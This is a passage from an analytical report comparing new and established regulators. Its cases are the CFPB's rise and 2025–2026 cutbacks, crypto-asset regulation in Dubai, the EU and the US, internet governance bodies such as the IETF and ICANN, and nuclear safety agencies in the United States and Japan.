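Other rules also start at $10 billion and could have caused the changes. But the same test on small business loans, which the CFPB doesn't oversee, showed no similar effect, so the results probably reflect CFPB supervision. The results don't show that the CFPB was better overall, because some risky borrowers gained protection while others may have found it harder to get a loan.

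They also don't show that newness caused the difference. Besides being new, the CFPB had a single purpose and energetic leadership. After the 2016 election, a Republican administration replaced its director, public enforcement actions fell by about 70%, and payments to consumers fell by 85%. Some of the decline in insured lending then reversed. Ageing does not easily explain such a sharp drop in a six-year-old agency. Weingast's political cycles model, in which agencies follow the politicians in charge, fits it well.

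### The CFPB in 2026

Much deeper cuts followed President Trump's return to office in 2025. In February, the CFPB's acting directors told staff to stop nearly all work, and in April the agency tried to dismiss about 87% of its workforce before a court intervened. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), by the inspector general for both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, describes some of the effects. The agency opened two investigations between February 2025 and January 2026 and dismissed 18 of its own lawsuits. It scheduled 64 examinations for 2026, compared with 200 completed in 2024.

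In March 2026 the acting director approved a smaller reduction. *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026), a memorandum from the deputy director, gives the figures.

| Division | Permanent posts authorised for 2025 | Staff in 2026 | Posts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Consumer complaints and education | 152 | 127 | 90 |
| Whole agency | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

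The CFPB has been unable to carry out this plan. In June an appeals court refused to allow immediate cuts and sent the case back to a lower court, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). The lower court then paused much of the case until two days after the Senate confirms a new director, or until 4 January 2027 if the Senate hasn't confirmed one by then. The administration says a smaller agency can still meet its legal duties, and senior officials have called the CFPB a politicised burden on business. The agency's defenders say the cuts would benefit the industry at consumers' expense.

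The CFPB is also constrained by its funding, which it draws from the Federal Reserve. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum it can draw by almost half. The limit for the 2026 financial year is $466.8 million. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, the administration estimates that the staff and activities protected by the court order cost $677.5 million a year. If that estimate is right, the agency will eventually have to shrink even if it keeps winning in court.

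Russell Vought, then the CFPB's acting director, had also refused to request any money from the Federal Reserve. A federal judge in Oregon ruled in September 2026 that this refusal was unlawful and unconstitutional, and two other judges had reached similar conclusions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). The administration had already suspended the policy.

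These disputes reveal a weakness in the CFPB's design. Its founders kept its budget out of Congress's annual negotiations to protect it from political pressure. But the director decides how much to request, and since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling the president has been able to dismiss the director at will. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* suggests that this control may explain why the agency's budget has risen and fallen so sharply.

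The next director may be Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the CFPB. A Senate committee approved the nomination by 13 votes to 11 in September, over Democratic objections that Johnson is too close to the industry, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). As of early December, the full Senate had not voted. The CFPB took its first enforcement action against Capital One, though a job move alone does not prove that the industry has captured the agency.

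### Three ways to regulate crypto-assets

Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, that people can hold and trade without a bank. Dubai founded a new regulator for them, the European Union passed a new law for its existing authorities to enforce, and the United States relied mainly on the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

| | Dubai | European Union | United States |
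|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | New body, new law | Established bodies, new law | Established bodies, mostly old laws |
| Full set of rules | February 2023, 11 months after the founding law | December 2024, 18 months after the law entered into force | No dedicated federal rules for trading platforms by the end of 2024 |
| First licences | Trial approvals in 2022 | December 2024 | No dedicated federal licence for trading platforms by the end of 2024 |
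| Example of early enforcement | 2023: $2.7 million fine for the exchange OPNX | March 2025: Germany stopped a company from issuing a token | July 2013: SEC charged the operator of a bitcoin fraud |

Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA) was the fastest at writing a full set of rules. The EU took more than four years to fully apply its law after the European Commission proposed it in September 2020. But the SEC brought its first bitcoin fraud case almost nine years before VARA existed. An established regulator can act at once against an offence involving a new technology if its general powers already cover that offence, but it may take much longer to tell honest firms what they are allowed to do.

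VARA's speed may have little to do with being new. A ruler's decree created it, whereas the EU had to win agreement from 27 governments and a parliament. Abu Dhabi is a better comparison because it is in the same country. The regulator of its international financial centre had already supervised ordinary finance since 2015 when it issued rules for crypto-assets in June 2018, almost four years before Dubai founded VARA.

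VARA also has something close to a dual mandate, because its founding law requires it to promote Dubai as a centre for virtual assets as well as to protect investors. It has still punished firms, suspending the licence of BitOasis, a prominent local exchange, in July 2023 for failing to meet conditions on time, and fining 19 companies in October 2025 for unlicensed activity or breaches of its marketing rules.

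A crypto firm licensed in one EU country can operate in all of them, so the EU's approach depends on the weakest national regulator. In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, reviewed Malta's licensing of one crypto firm and concluded that the Maltese regulator had enough staff and expertise but had granted the licence before resolving some important issues. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving supervision of crypto firms to the European authority, an established body that opened in 2011.

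The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, tested several of these regulators. VARA had approved an FTX subsidiary that year, but the subsidiary had not yet taken on customers in Dubai. Cyprus had licensed FTX's European arm under an older law on investment firms and suspended it as the group collapsed. In the United States, the CFTC supervised a small FTX company called LedgerX, which had kept its customers' money separate and stayed solvent. The SEC had taken no action against the main exchange, which operated from the Bahamas under a digital assets law passed in 2020.

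FTX's Japanese customers could start withdrawing their money in February 2023, well before most others. After earlier thefts from Japanese exchanges, Japan's Financial Services Agency, founded in 2000, had required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. Both in Japan and at LedgerX, a regulator older than cryptocurrency had protected customers by enforcing a specific rule before the crisis.

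Established American regulators are also exposed to elections. The SEC sued the exchange Coinbase in June 2023 for operating without registration, then dropped the case in February 2025 under new leadership. This reversal came before any change in the law and resembles what happened at the much younger CFPB.

### Can a sandbox make an old regulator act like a new one?

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a new product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which took over the FSA's work on the treatment of customers, opened the best-known one in 2016. A firm must first show that its idea is new and could benefit consumers. It then agrees limits on the test with a case officer and, if it needs a licence, receives a restricted one. Tests typically last up to six months.

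In a 2017 review, the Financial Conduct Authority reported that 146 firms had applied to the first two rounds of its regulatory sandbox. It accepted 50, and 41 of them tested a product. About 90% of those that completed the first round moved towards a wider launch. The regulator had chosen promising firms and the review had no comparison group, so this figure doesn't show whether the sandbox helped them.

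Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) addressed part of this problem in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements. They compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that had not, using the fact that firms entered at different times. Entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15% and made the firm about 50% more likely to raise any. The researchers think the regulator's scrutiny reassured investors who knew little about the firm. Selection could still explain some of the effect if the regulator spotted good firms just before investors did.

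Extra investment benefits firms, but it doesn't show that customers were safer or that the regulator made better rules afterwards. Investors might value the sandbox because it signals a friendly regulator. Data on complaints or losses among customers of sandbox firms would be better evidence of the quality of regulation.

Established regulators can run sandboxes too. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, founded in 1971, introduced one in the same year as Britain. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries and territories. Sandboxes can give an old regulator experience with a technology before it writes general rules. But they take a lot of staff time per firm, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees tens of thousands of firms that have never been in its sandbox.

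## Did new internet bodies outperform the established telecoms bodies?

Unlike financial regulators, the internet's main governing bodies mostly have no laws to enforce. Companies and governments follow their decisions because a network is useful only if everyone on it uses the same rules.

The internet needs common decision-makers to set protocols (the technical rules by which computers exchange data) and to assign names and addresses, so that a web address leads to the same place everywhere. New bodies won both jobs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which first met in 1986, writes many of the protocols. Its older rivals were the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the telephone authorities. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), founded in 1998, oversees names and addresses. Its older rival was the International Telecommunication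 Union (ITU), which dates from 1865.

The internet's protocols spread much faster than the rival design, but they predated the IETF and benefited greatly from US public funding. ICANN has kept the naming system working, and people active in internet governance have more confidence in it than in the ITU. However, it took 18 years to leave US government oversight, and few of its applicants come from poorer regions.

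### Two ways to write a standard

A traditional telephone call reserves a line between two people. Computer networks instead split a message into packets, which the receiving computer puts back together. In the 1970s engineers disagreed about how packets should travel. IBM and the telephone monopolies wanted "virtual circuits", which imitated a telephone line by setting up a connection first. Their opponents preferred "datagrams", packets that travel separately, like letters in the post.

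In 1975 an international group of researchers submitted a datagram protocol to the ITU's committee on telephone and telegraph standards. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how telecoms engineers dominated the committee, which rejected the protocol as too risky and untested. The following year the committee published a standard that used virtual circuits. Caution about an untested protocol was reasonable, but the telephone companies also had revenue to protect.

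The researchers then split. Their chairman, Vint Cerf, joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Bob Kahn led a small community of contractors who developed TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols. Many of the others turned to ISO, which in 1977 set up a committee for a rival design called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI).

| | OSI | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Delegates from national standards bodies, many of them company employees | Anyone, as an individual |
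| Decision | Four successive drafts, with formal votes by national bodies | "Rough consensus", as judged by the chair of a working group |
| Practical test | Agreement on a document, often before products existed | By 1992, two independent programs that worked together before a standard could advance |
| Price of the standard | Sold on paper, one copy at a time | Free |

OSI's first full meeting, in 1978, drew dozens of delegates from ten countries, and most had a product or project to protect. According to Russell, IBM's representatives skilfully steered the discussion towards their company's interests. Delegates even argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". When they couldn't choose between datagrams and virtual circuits, they included both.

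Compromises of this kind help a document pass a vote but can stop machines from communicating. A standard with ten independent yes-or-no options allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 compliant versions, and two companies could easily choose incompatible ones. The IETF's practical test exposes such problems early by checking whether programs written by different people can exchange data. Engineers can then remove an option or clarify an instruction before thousands of customers depend on the standard.

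### What the winner owed to public money

The IETF's procedure can't fully explain TCP/IP's victory, because the protocols were in use before the IETF existed. Cerf and Kahn published the first design in 1974. ARPA and another defence agency later paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting its network's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. The IETF first met three years later.

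The engineer David Clark coined the IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code", in 1992. Russell (2014) quotes it in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, a chapter whose title points to autocratic design as a reason for the internet's success. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) includes a summary of Russell's argument by Andrew Sullivan, who adds that the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the Defense Department. OSI's committees had to satisfy competing computer companies, telephone monopolies and governments.

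Existing users mattered too. In the mailing-list post *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) accepted most of Russell's history but thought it put too much weight on procedure and too little on TCP/IP's head start. Suppose 1,000 computers use one network and 500 use another. A newcomer can reach twice as many machines by joining the larger network, and each person who joins makes it more attractive to the next.

The US and European governments backed OSI. In 1988 the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compatible computers starting in August 1990, even though the US government was also the main sponsor of TCP/IP. But companies could download TCP/IP for free and use it immediately, and by the mid-1990s it had become the world's standard. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

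This contest gives only limited support to the case for new institutions. ARPA was 16 years old when Cerf and Kahn published their design for TCP/IP, while the OSI committee was younger than the protocol it lost to. The difference in speed was also smaller than is often claimed. TCP/IP took nearly nine years from publication to compulsory use on ARPA's network. The OSI committee published its basic model in seven, though that model only divided the work into layers, and many of the protocols for those layers came later. The clearest advantage of the internet's designers was that companies with old products to defend could not block or complicate their decisions.

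The IETF deserves more credit for the years after 1986, when the network grew from a research project into a worldwide service without splitting into incompatible parts.

### What speed cost

The early designers mostly knew and trusted one another, and their protocols reflected this. Email had no reliable way to check who had sent a message, which later helped spammers and fraudsters. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of those online.

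Internet routing illustrates both the benefit and the drawback of speed. In January 1989 two engineers at an IETF meeting sketched a new protocol on napkins, and they published it that June. Networks still use its descendant to announce which addresses they can reach. The original had no way to check whether these announcements were true. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company, while trying to block YouTube inside the country, wrongly announced a route to YouTube's addresses, and much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours. The IETF didn't publish its main standards for checking announcements until 2012, and networks have adopted them gradually.

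Slower procedures did not guarantee security, though. The ITU's 1980 signalling system for telephone networks was also designed as if everyone connected to it could be trusted. In 2017 thieves used this weakness to intercept text messages and empty German bank accounts. But the established bodies did contribute an important part of the internet's later security. The certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity are based on a 1988 ITU standard, written as part of the OSI effort.

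The early designers also made addresses too short. Each has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, but the network now has about six billion users. In July 1992 the Internet Activities Board, a small committee of senior engineers, recommended considering an OSI protocol with longer addresses. Hundreds of engineers at an IETF meeting protested, and the board lost its authority over standards.

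Russell sees prejudice against OSI in this revolt. Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time of the revolt, disagrees in *OSI*. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the board chose it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. On his account, the engineers were defending their procedure. Either way, the eventual replacement was slow to spread. The IETF defined it in 1996, with longer addresses, but it carried only about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. By 2024, more than 40% of Google's users were connecting with it. Because a body like the IETF can't order a change, it has to wait until companies find the change worth paying for.

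### Who should assign names?

For years Jon Postel, a researcher at the University of Southern California, kept the internet's central lists of names and addresses under US government contracts. This worked while the network was small, but by the mid-1990s .com names were valuable, and a company called Network Solutions had a monopoly on selling them.

The ITU had a plausible claim to take over. It already coordinated telephone country codes, radio frequencies and satellite positions. It was also a treaty organisation in which each member state had a vote. In 1997 Postel and other engineers agreed with the ITU and other organisations on a plan to add new domain endings and open their sale to competition. The US government rejected the plan. It wanted a private body, which it thought would be more flexible, and ICANN opened in California in 1998 under an agreement with the Commerce Department.

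ICANN sets rules for the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and coordinates the supply of those addresses. It doesn't run the internet or decide what websites may publish. Committees of domain companies, other businesses, engineers, campaigners and individual users develop its policies, and also have seats on its board or help to choose its members. Governments have their own committee, but it mostly gives advice. This arrangement is called "multistakeholder" governance.

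ICANN started work quickly. By January 2000 a panel had issued the first decision under ICANN's procedure for disputes between trademark owners and domain name holders. ICANN took much longer to become independent of the US government, which had planned to end its oversight by September 2000 but kept extending it. The Commerce Department also continued to authorise changes to the master list of domain endings. In 2005 the department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed ending for pornography. ICANN rejected the proposal in 2007, then approved it in 2011 after an independent panel criticised the rejection.

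Many governments objected to one country having this role. At United Nations summits in 2003 and 2005, they argued about whether an intergovernmental body should take it over. The compromise was the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners could discuss policy but not make binding decisions.

The disagreement sharpened in December 2012, when the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise its telecommunications treaty. The new text covered unwanted bulk messages and network security, and an attached non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to play an active part in the internet's development. Supporters saw these as ordinary subjects for governments to discuss, while opponents feared they could lead to censorship and state control. Eighty-nine countries signed the treaty, but 55, including the United States and most of the European Union, did not.

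A majority of states had agreed, but many of the countries that stayed out had large networks and leading internet companies. The ITU has the formal authority of a treaty body, but it could not make these countries follow the new text, just as the IETF cannot make unwilling participants cooperate.

In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the US role at ICANN harder to defend. The Commerce Department announced in March 2014 that it would give up its oversight, provided that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. ICANN's participants spent two years writing new rules that let their committees reject its budget and remove its directors. The last US contract expired at the end of September 2016. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, considers the handover a breakthrough that weakened the charge of American control. She was the chief career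 official who managed it, so her view is informed but not neutral.

### Participation or representation?

The case for ICANN's model is that people who build, sell and use the network take part directly and know how a rule would work. A government may also represent its citizens badly, especially if it censors what they read. But participation requires time and money, so companies with a financial interest are more likely to attend than ordinary users. Representation by states gives small countries an equal vote and creates a clear chain of responsibility, at least where voters can remove the government.

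In 2000, ICANN let internet users directly elect five directors. About 34,000 people voted, roughly one in every 10,000 users worldwide. ICANN abolished the elections in 2002. Individual users still have a committee, but Jongen and Scholte (2021) point out in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* that its participants select themselves and have little systematic contact with the wider public.

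A dispute over .amazon forced ICANN to choose between the two principles. The retailer Amazon applied for the name in 2012. Brazil, Peru and other countries in the Amazon region objected that a company should not control the name of a place they shared. ICANN's governmental committee advised against the application, and ICANN rejected it in 2014. An independent panel found in 2017 that the board should have examined the reasons for that advice more carefully. ICANN approved the name in 2019, although the countries still objected. They would probably have had more power to stop it under a system of representation by states.

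In 2018 and 2019, Jongen and Scholte interviewed 529 participants in internet governance and asked them to rate their confidence in these bodies from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Of the respondents, 467 were ICANN "insiders": all 30 people who had served on its board since 2015, 132 staff and 305 participants in its policymaking. The other 62 were active in internet governance but not in ICANN.

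| | First year | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | 1986 | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional address registries | 1992 to 2005 | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 1998 | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Internet Governance Forum | 2006 | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Own national government | – | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| ITU | 1865 | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Jongen and Scholte conclude that confidence was generally lower where states had more influence. Newness doesn't explain the scores well. The ITU, the oldest international body in the survey, scored lowest, but among the four newer bodies, insiders had the most confidence in the oldest, the IETF. ICANN was about 20 years old at the time, so the survey doesn't measure how people regarded it in its first decade.

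The sample favours ICANN's model. About 88% of respondents were ICANN insiders, and people who distrust non-state governance may never have joined ICANN. Its board and staff gave it average scores of 3.00 and 3.11, compared with 2.45 from other insiders. But even the outsiders rated ICANN above the ITU. These outsiders were regular participants in the Internet Governance Forum, which helps to explain why they rated the forum so highly. Of those asked, 28% said they didn't know enough to judge the ITU.

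A second survey covered 860 leaders in politics, business, the media and other fields, from six countries and from international organisations. Almost half gave no opinion of ICANN. The rest rated it 1.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 3, placing it fifth of 14 global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank and well behind the World Health Organization.

Confidence in ICANN also depended on involvement in its work. Insiders from sub-Saharan Africa gave it 2.72 out of 4, slightly more than the 2.51 from North Americans. But among leaders outside internet policy, South Africans gave it 1.29 out of 3, compared with 1.93 from Americans. ICANN had spent heavily on bringing people from poorer regions to its meetings. This may have won over those who came without changing opinion at home, although people who already liked ICANN may also have been more willing to attend. Jongen and Scholte (2022)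 found that ICANN's participants favour greater equality in principle but are unlikely to prioritise it in practice.

### Does the domain industry control ICANN?

The companies that sell domain names help to make ICANN's rules and provide most of its income, so capture is an obvious worry. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture first requires a definition of the public interest, which here might mean stable, affordable names and a real choice of suppliers.

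The first test case is ICANN's largest expansion of domain endings. In June 2011, when there were only 22 general endings such as .com and .org, its board voted to accept applications for almost any ending. Weeks later its chairman, Peter Dengate Thrush, who had supported the plan, joined a company that intended to apply for several. The US Federal Trade Commission, an established regulator, warned that a rapid expansion could help fraudsters and make brand owners buy names just to stop others from using them. ICANN went ahead and received 1,930 applications. It had set the fee at $185,000 per application to cover its costs, and the total came to about $357 million.

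The industry gained new products, and ICANN gained new sources of annual income. But there was also a public-interest argument for ending the scarcity of names, and people have bought many of the new ones. According to CircleID's *From Apps to Agents*, written by an employee of a domain company, the new endings account for 52.9 million of the world's 401.6 million registered names, or about 13%. Some of these belong to speculators or to companies protecting their brands, so the figure overstates the benefit. Because the public benefited too, the evidence supports at most a suspicion of weak capture, and it does not prove that the industry caused ICANN to act against the public interest.

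The second case is .org, a domain many charities use. Its operator, Public Interest Registry, is a non-profit owned by the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation. In 2019 ICANN removed the limit on .org prices. Murphy (2020) reports in *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate* that more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change and about six supported it. Many of the objections followed a template, so they don't measure public opinion precisely, but ICANN plainly gave them little weight.

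That November the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private investment firm, for $1.13 billion. ICANN's former chief executive Fadi Chehadé was advising Ethos. The registry would have become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. The Internet Society would have received a large endowment to replace the nearly $50 million a year the registry was giving it.

ICANN's board refused to approve Ethos's .org buyout on 30 April 2020. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives the main reasons: the deal's debt would not benefit .org's users, the new owner would answer to investors, and its promises to the .org community were untested. Ethos replied that the decision "sets a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

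A regulator under strong industry control would probably have approved the sale. But two weeks before the decision, California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN because it is a Californian non-profit, had urged it to reject the sale and threatened to take whatever action was necessary. The board had already spent months questioning the deal and hearing objections, so it might have refused anyway. Still, its decision doesn't clearly show that ICANN could resist the industry alone. The attorney general's intervention also shows that an American official could put legal pressure on ICANN more than three years after federal oversight ended.

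### The arrangement in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the United Nations completed a 20-year review of the summits that created the Internet Governance Forum. The *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* accepts that internet governance must remain multistakeholder and makes the forum permanent. No state asked for a vote, according to CircleID's *A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*.

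Not every government was satisfied with the agreement. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that developing countries complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly shaped decisions. Some discussion centred on giving governments their own part of the forum, and the compromise was a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, by an adviser to the negotiations, describes the resolution as largely aspirational and notes that it mostly preserves a 20-year-old framework. States may have accepted it partly because it required little of them.

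ICANN's new round of domain endings gives some support to the developing countries' complaint. It opened in April 2026, 14 years after the previous one, although ICANN had originally hoped to hold rounds about a year apart. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* gives the regional totals.

| Region | Applications in 2012 | Applications in 2026 |
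|---|---|---|
| North America | 911 | 864 |
| Europe | 675 | 504 |
| Asia, Australia and the Pacific | 303 | 215 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | 11 |
| Africa | 17 | 16 |

Africa's share of applications to ICANN was about 1% in both rounds, while African states have more than a quarter of the votes at the ITU. These shares were never likely to be equal, because an application is a business investment and the standard fee in the latest round was $227,000. But ICANN offered discounts to applicants who needed them, and its years of outreach have not produced many more African applications.

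ICANN changed one rule that had benefited the industry. In the 2012 round, applicants for the same domain ending could hold a private auction and split the winning bid among the losers. If three companies applied and the winner paid $3 million, each loser could collect $1.5 million, which rewarded companies for applying even if they didn't want the name. CircleID's *After the Close* reports that the new rules ban such settlements. Investors with large collections of domain endings still led the new round.

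The ITU is still interested in the internet. Before its November 2026 conference in Doha, members proposed work on domain name security and internet identifiers, and African countries proposed changes to the review of the telecommunications treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* (2026). Alexander thinks the open conflicts between democracies and the governments of Russia and China are fading. ICANN is now a non-state member of the ITU's development section.

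The results in Doha are harder to check. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* (2026) reports that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how governments had settled the internet proposals, and that only authorised users could read the provisional agreement. By contrast, ICANN has published the records of its new domain applications and will take public comments on them until March 2027.

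## What happened when nuclear power and fertility treatment got new regulators?

ICANN and the IETF depend largely on voluntary cooperation, but running a nuclear reactor, or creating human embryos in a British laboratory, requires a licence. Governments founded special bodies to issue these licences. Several of these bodies faced serious tests at a similar age but had different duties, so it is easier to separate the effect of a regulator's newness from the effect of its design here than in finance or telecoms.

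### A regulator that also had to promote

The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, when nuclear technology was a government monopoly devoted mostly to weapons. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, who were historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that these duties proved incompatible within one agency.

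The AEC could show progress in promoting nuclear power more easily than in ensuring its safety. People could see a reactor being built, but safety was largely a matter of judgment, and officials could assume that science would settle any open questions later. In 1955 one commissioner warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, within 30 miles of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. During the review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group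 resolve the safety questions before the reactor operated. They also refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan.

Congressional staff then considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people. Congress instead gave the expert panel a permanent legal role in 1957, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing for every reactor.

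By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that a melted core might break through the containment building. Safety therefore depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water. The AEC planned a reactor to test these systems, but diverted money from this and other safety research to fast breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the water from reaching the core, and about 90% of the water escaped through the same break that had drained the model.

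The model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. Utilities were pressing for faster licences at the time, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder programme.

The AEC became slower to issue construction permits in the late 1960s, even though it had a duty to promote nuclear power. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a report from a think tank that favours nuclear power, reports that the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by half, so each employee had about four times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

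Walker and Wellock credit the AEC's regulatory staff with imposing strict requirements over the industry's protests. In 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders that the agency would act as a referee and stop fighting their political battles. This change didn't require a new institution, but it failed to restore public trust.

Safety campaigners favoured a split because they wanted a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth. After the 1973 oil embargo, supporters of nuclear power, including President Nixon, also wanted a new agency, but so that plants could be licensed faster. President Ford signed the law in October 1974. It gave research and promotion to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and both opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

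### Did the split change how the regulator behaved?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work and many of the staff who did it, but its commissioners now had the final say on safety and no duty to promote the industry.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its operators misread the problem and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. President Carter's commission on the accident found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that the agency was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put overall safety first. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on.

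The NRC changed much more after the accident than it had after the split. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and set up an office to study operating data. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

Inherited attitudes probably explain some of the delay, as they did at the Office of Thrift Supervision. But the NRC was only four years old in 1979, so its failure to share warnings could also reflect the liability of newness.

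### Japan's two new regulators

Japan's nuclear regulator was also young when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had opened in January 2001. It belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs within the ministry.

*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations of the accident and finds that the organisers of each expected the other three to be biased. The parliamentary inquiry, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, concluded in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the electricity industry had captured its regulators.

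The inquiry gave specific evidence for this. When another government safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered in 1993 whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, it asked the operators to explain why this was unnecessary. In 2006 the safety agency told operators to check their plants against tougher earthquake guidelines. Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, privately postponed the work until 2016, and the agency did not force it to act sooner. The inquiry also found that the agency's officials knew less than the companies they supervised, which fits Agrell and Gautier's account of soft capture.

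Parliament had already passed a law in June 2012 to replace the agency, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September. Most of its first staff came from the old regulators. To weaken their ties with the economy ministry, the law barred them from returning to jobs that promoted nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions for the first five years.

| | Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Nuclear Regulation Authority |
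|---|---|---|
| Position | Part of the economy ministry | Independent commission attached to the environment ministry |
| Leadership | Ministry officials | Five commissioners whom parliament must approve |
| New standards for existing reactors | Largely left to operators | Compulsory before restart |
| Notable decision | February 2011: let Fukushima's oldest reactor run for another ten years | November 2024: refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart |

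The new authority has been much stricter. By the end of 2025, owners had applied to run 27 reactors under its standards. It had cleared 18 and refused one, Tsuruga 2, because the owner could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The main safety approval took 14 months for the first reactors to pass, at Sendai, and twelve years for Tomari 3. Some of the delay came from operators that submitted poor evidence. Tsuruga's owner, for example, had altered records of the rock beneath the site.

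A reactor can pass a regulator's review and still be unsafe. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2026) describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which an operator completes the tasks a regulator sets and everyone then treats the plant as safe. Alternatively, the regulator can set a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and the operator must work out how to meet it.

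The authority has not won everyone's trust either. In 2016 a court halted two reactors at Takahama that the authority had cleared. In 2023 the authority supported new rules that fitted a government plan to let reactors run for more than 60 years. One of its five commissioners voted against the rules, objecting that the change did not make reactors safer.

### Has the American regulator become too cautious?

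Critics have called the NRC both too lenient and too harsh, sometimes at the same time. In a 1994 study that utilities paid for, 41% of the plant employees surveyed said the NRC had retaliated when they did not accept its requests. Two years later, the watchdog group POGO accused the NRC in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* of leaving serious safety problems unresolved for nearly twenty years. Both complaints could be true if inspectors were pursuing minor breaches while missing larger dangers.

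In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) budget by a third. In 2000 the NRC introduced a system that graded problems by their importance to safety, and both the industry and a prominent critic of nuclear power praised the result. The NRC was then 25 years old, so an established regulator could change its methods when politicians demanded it.

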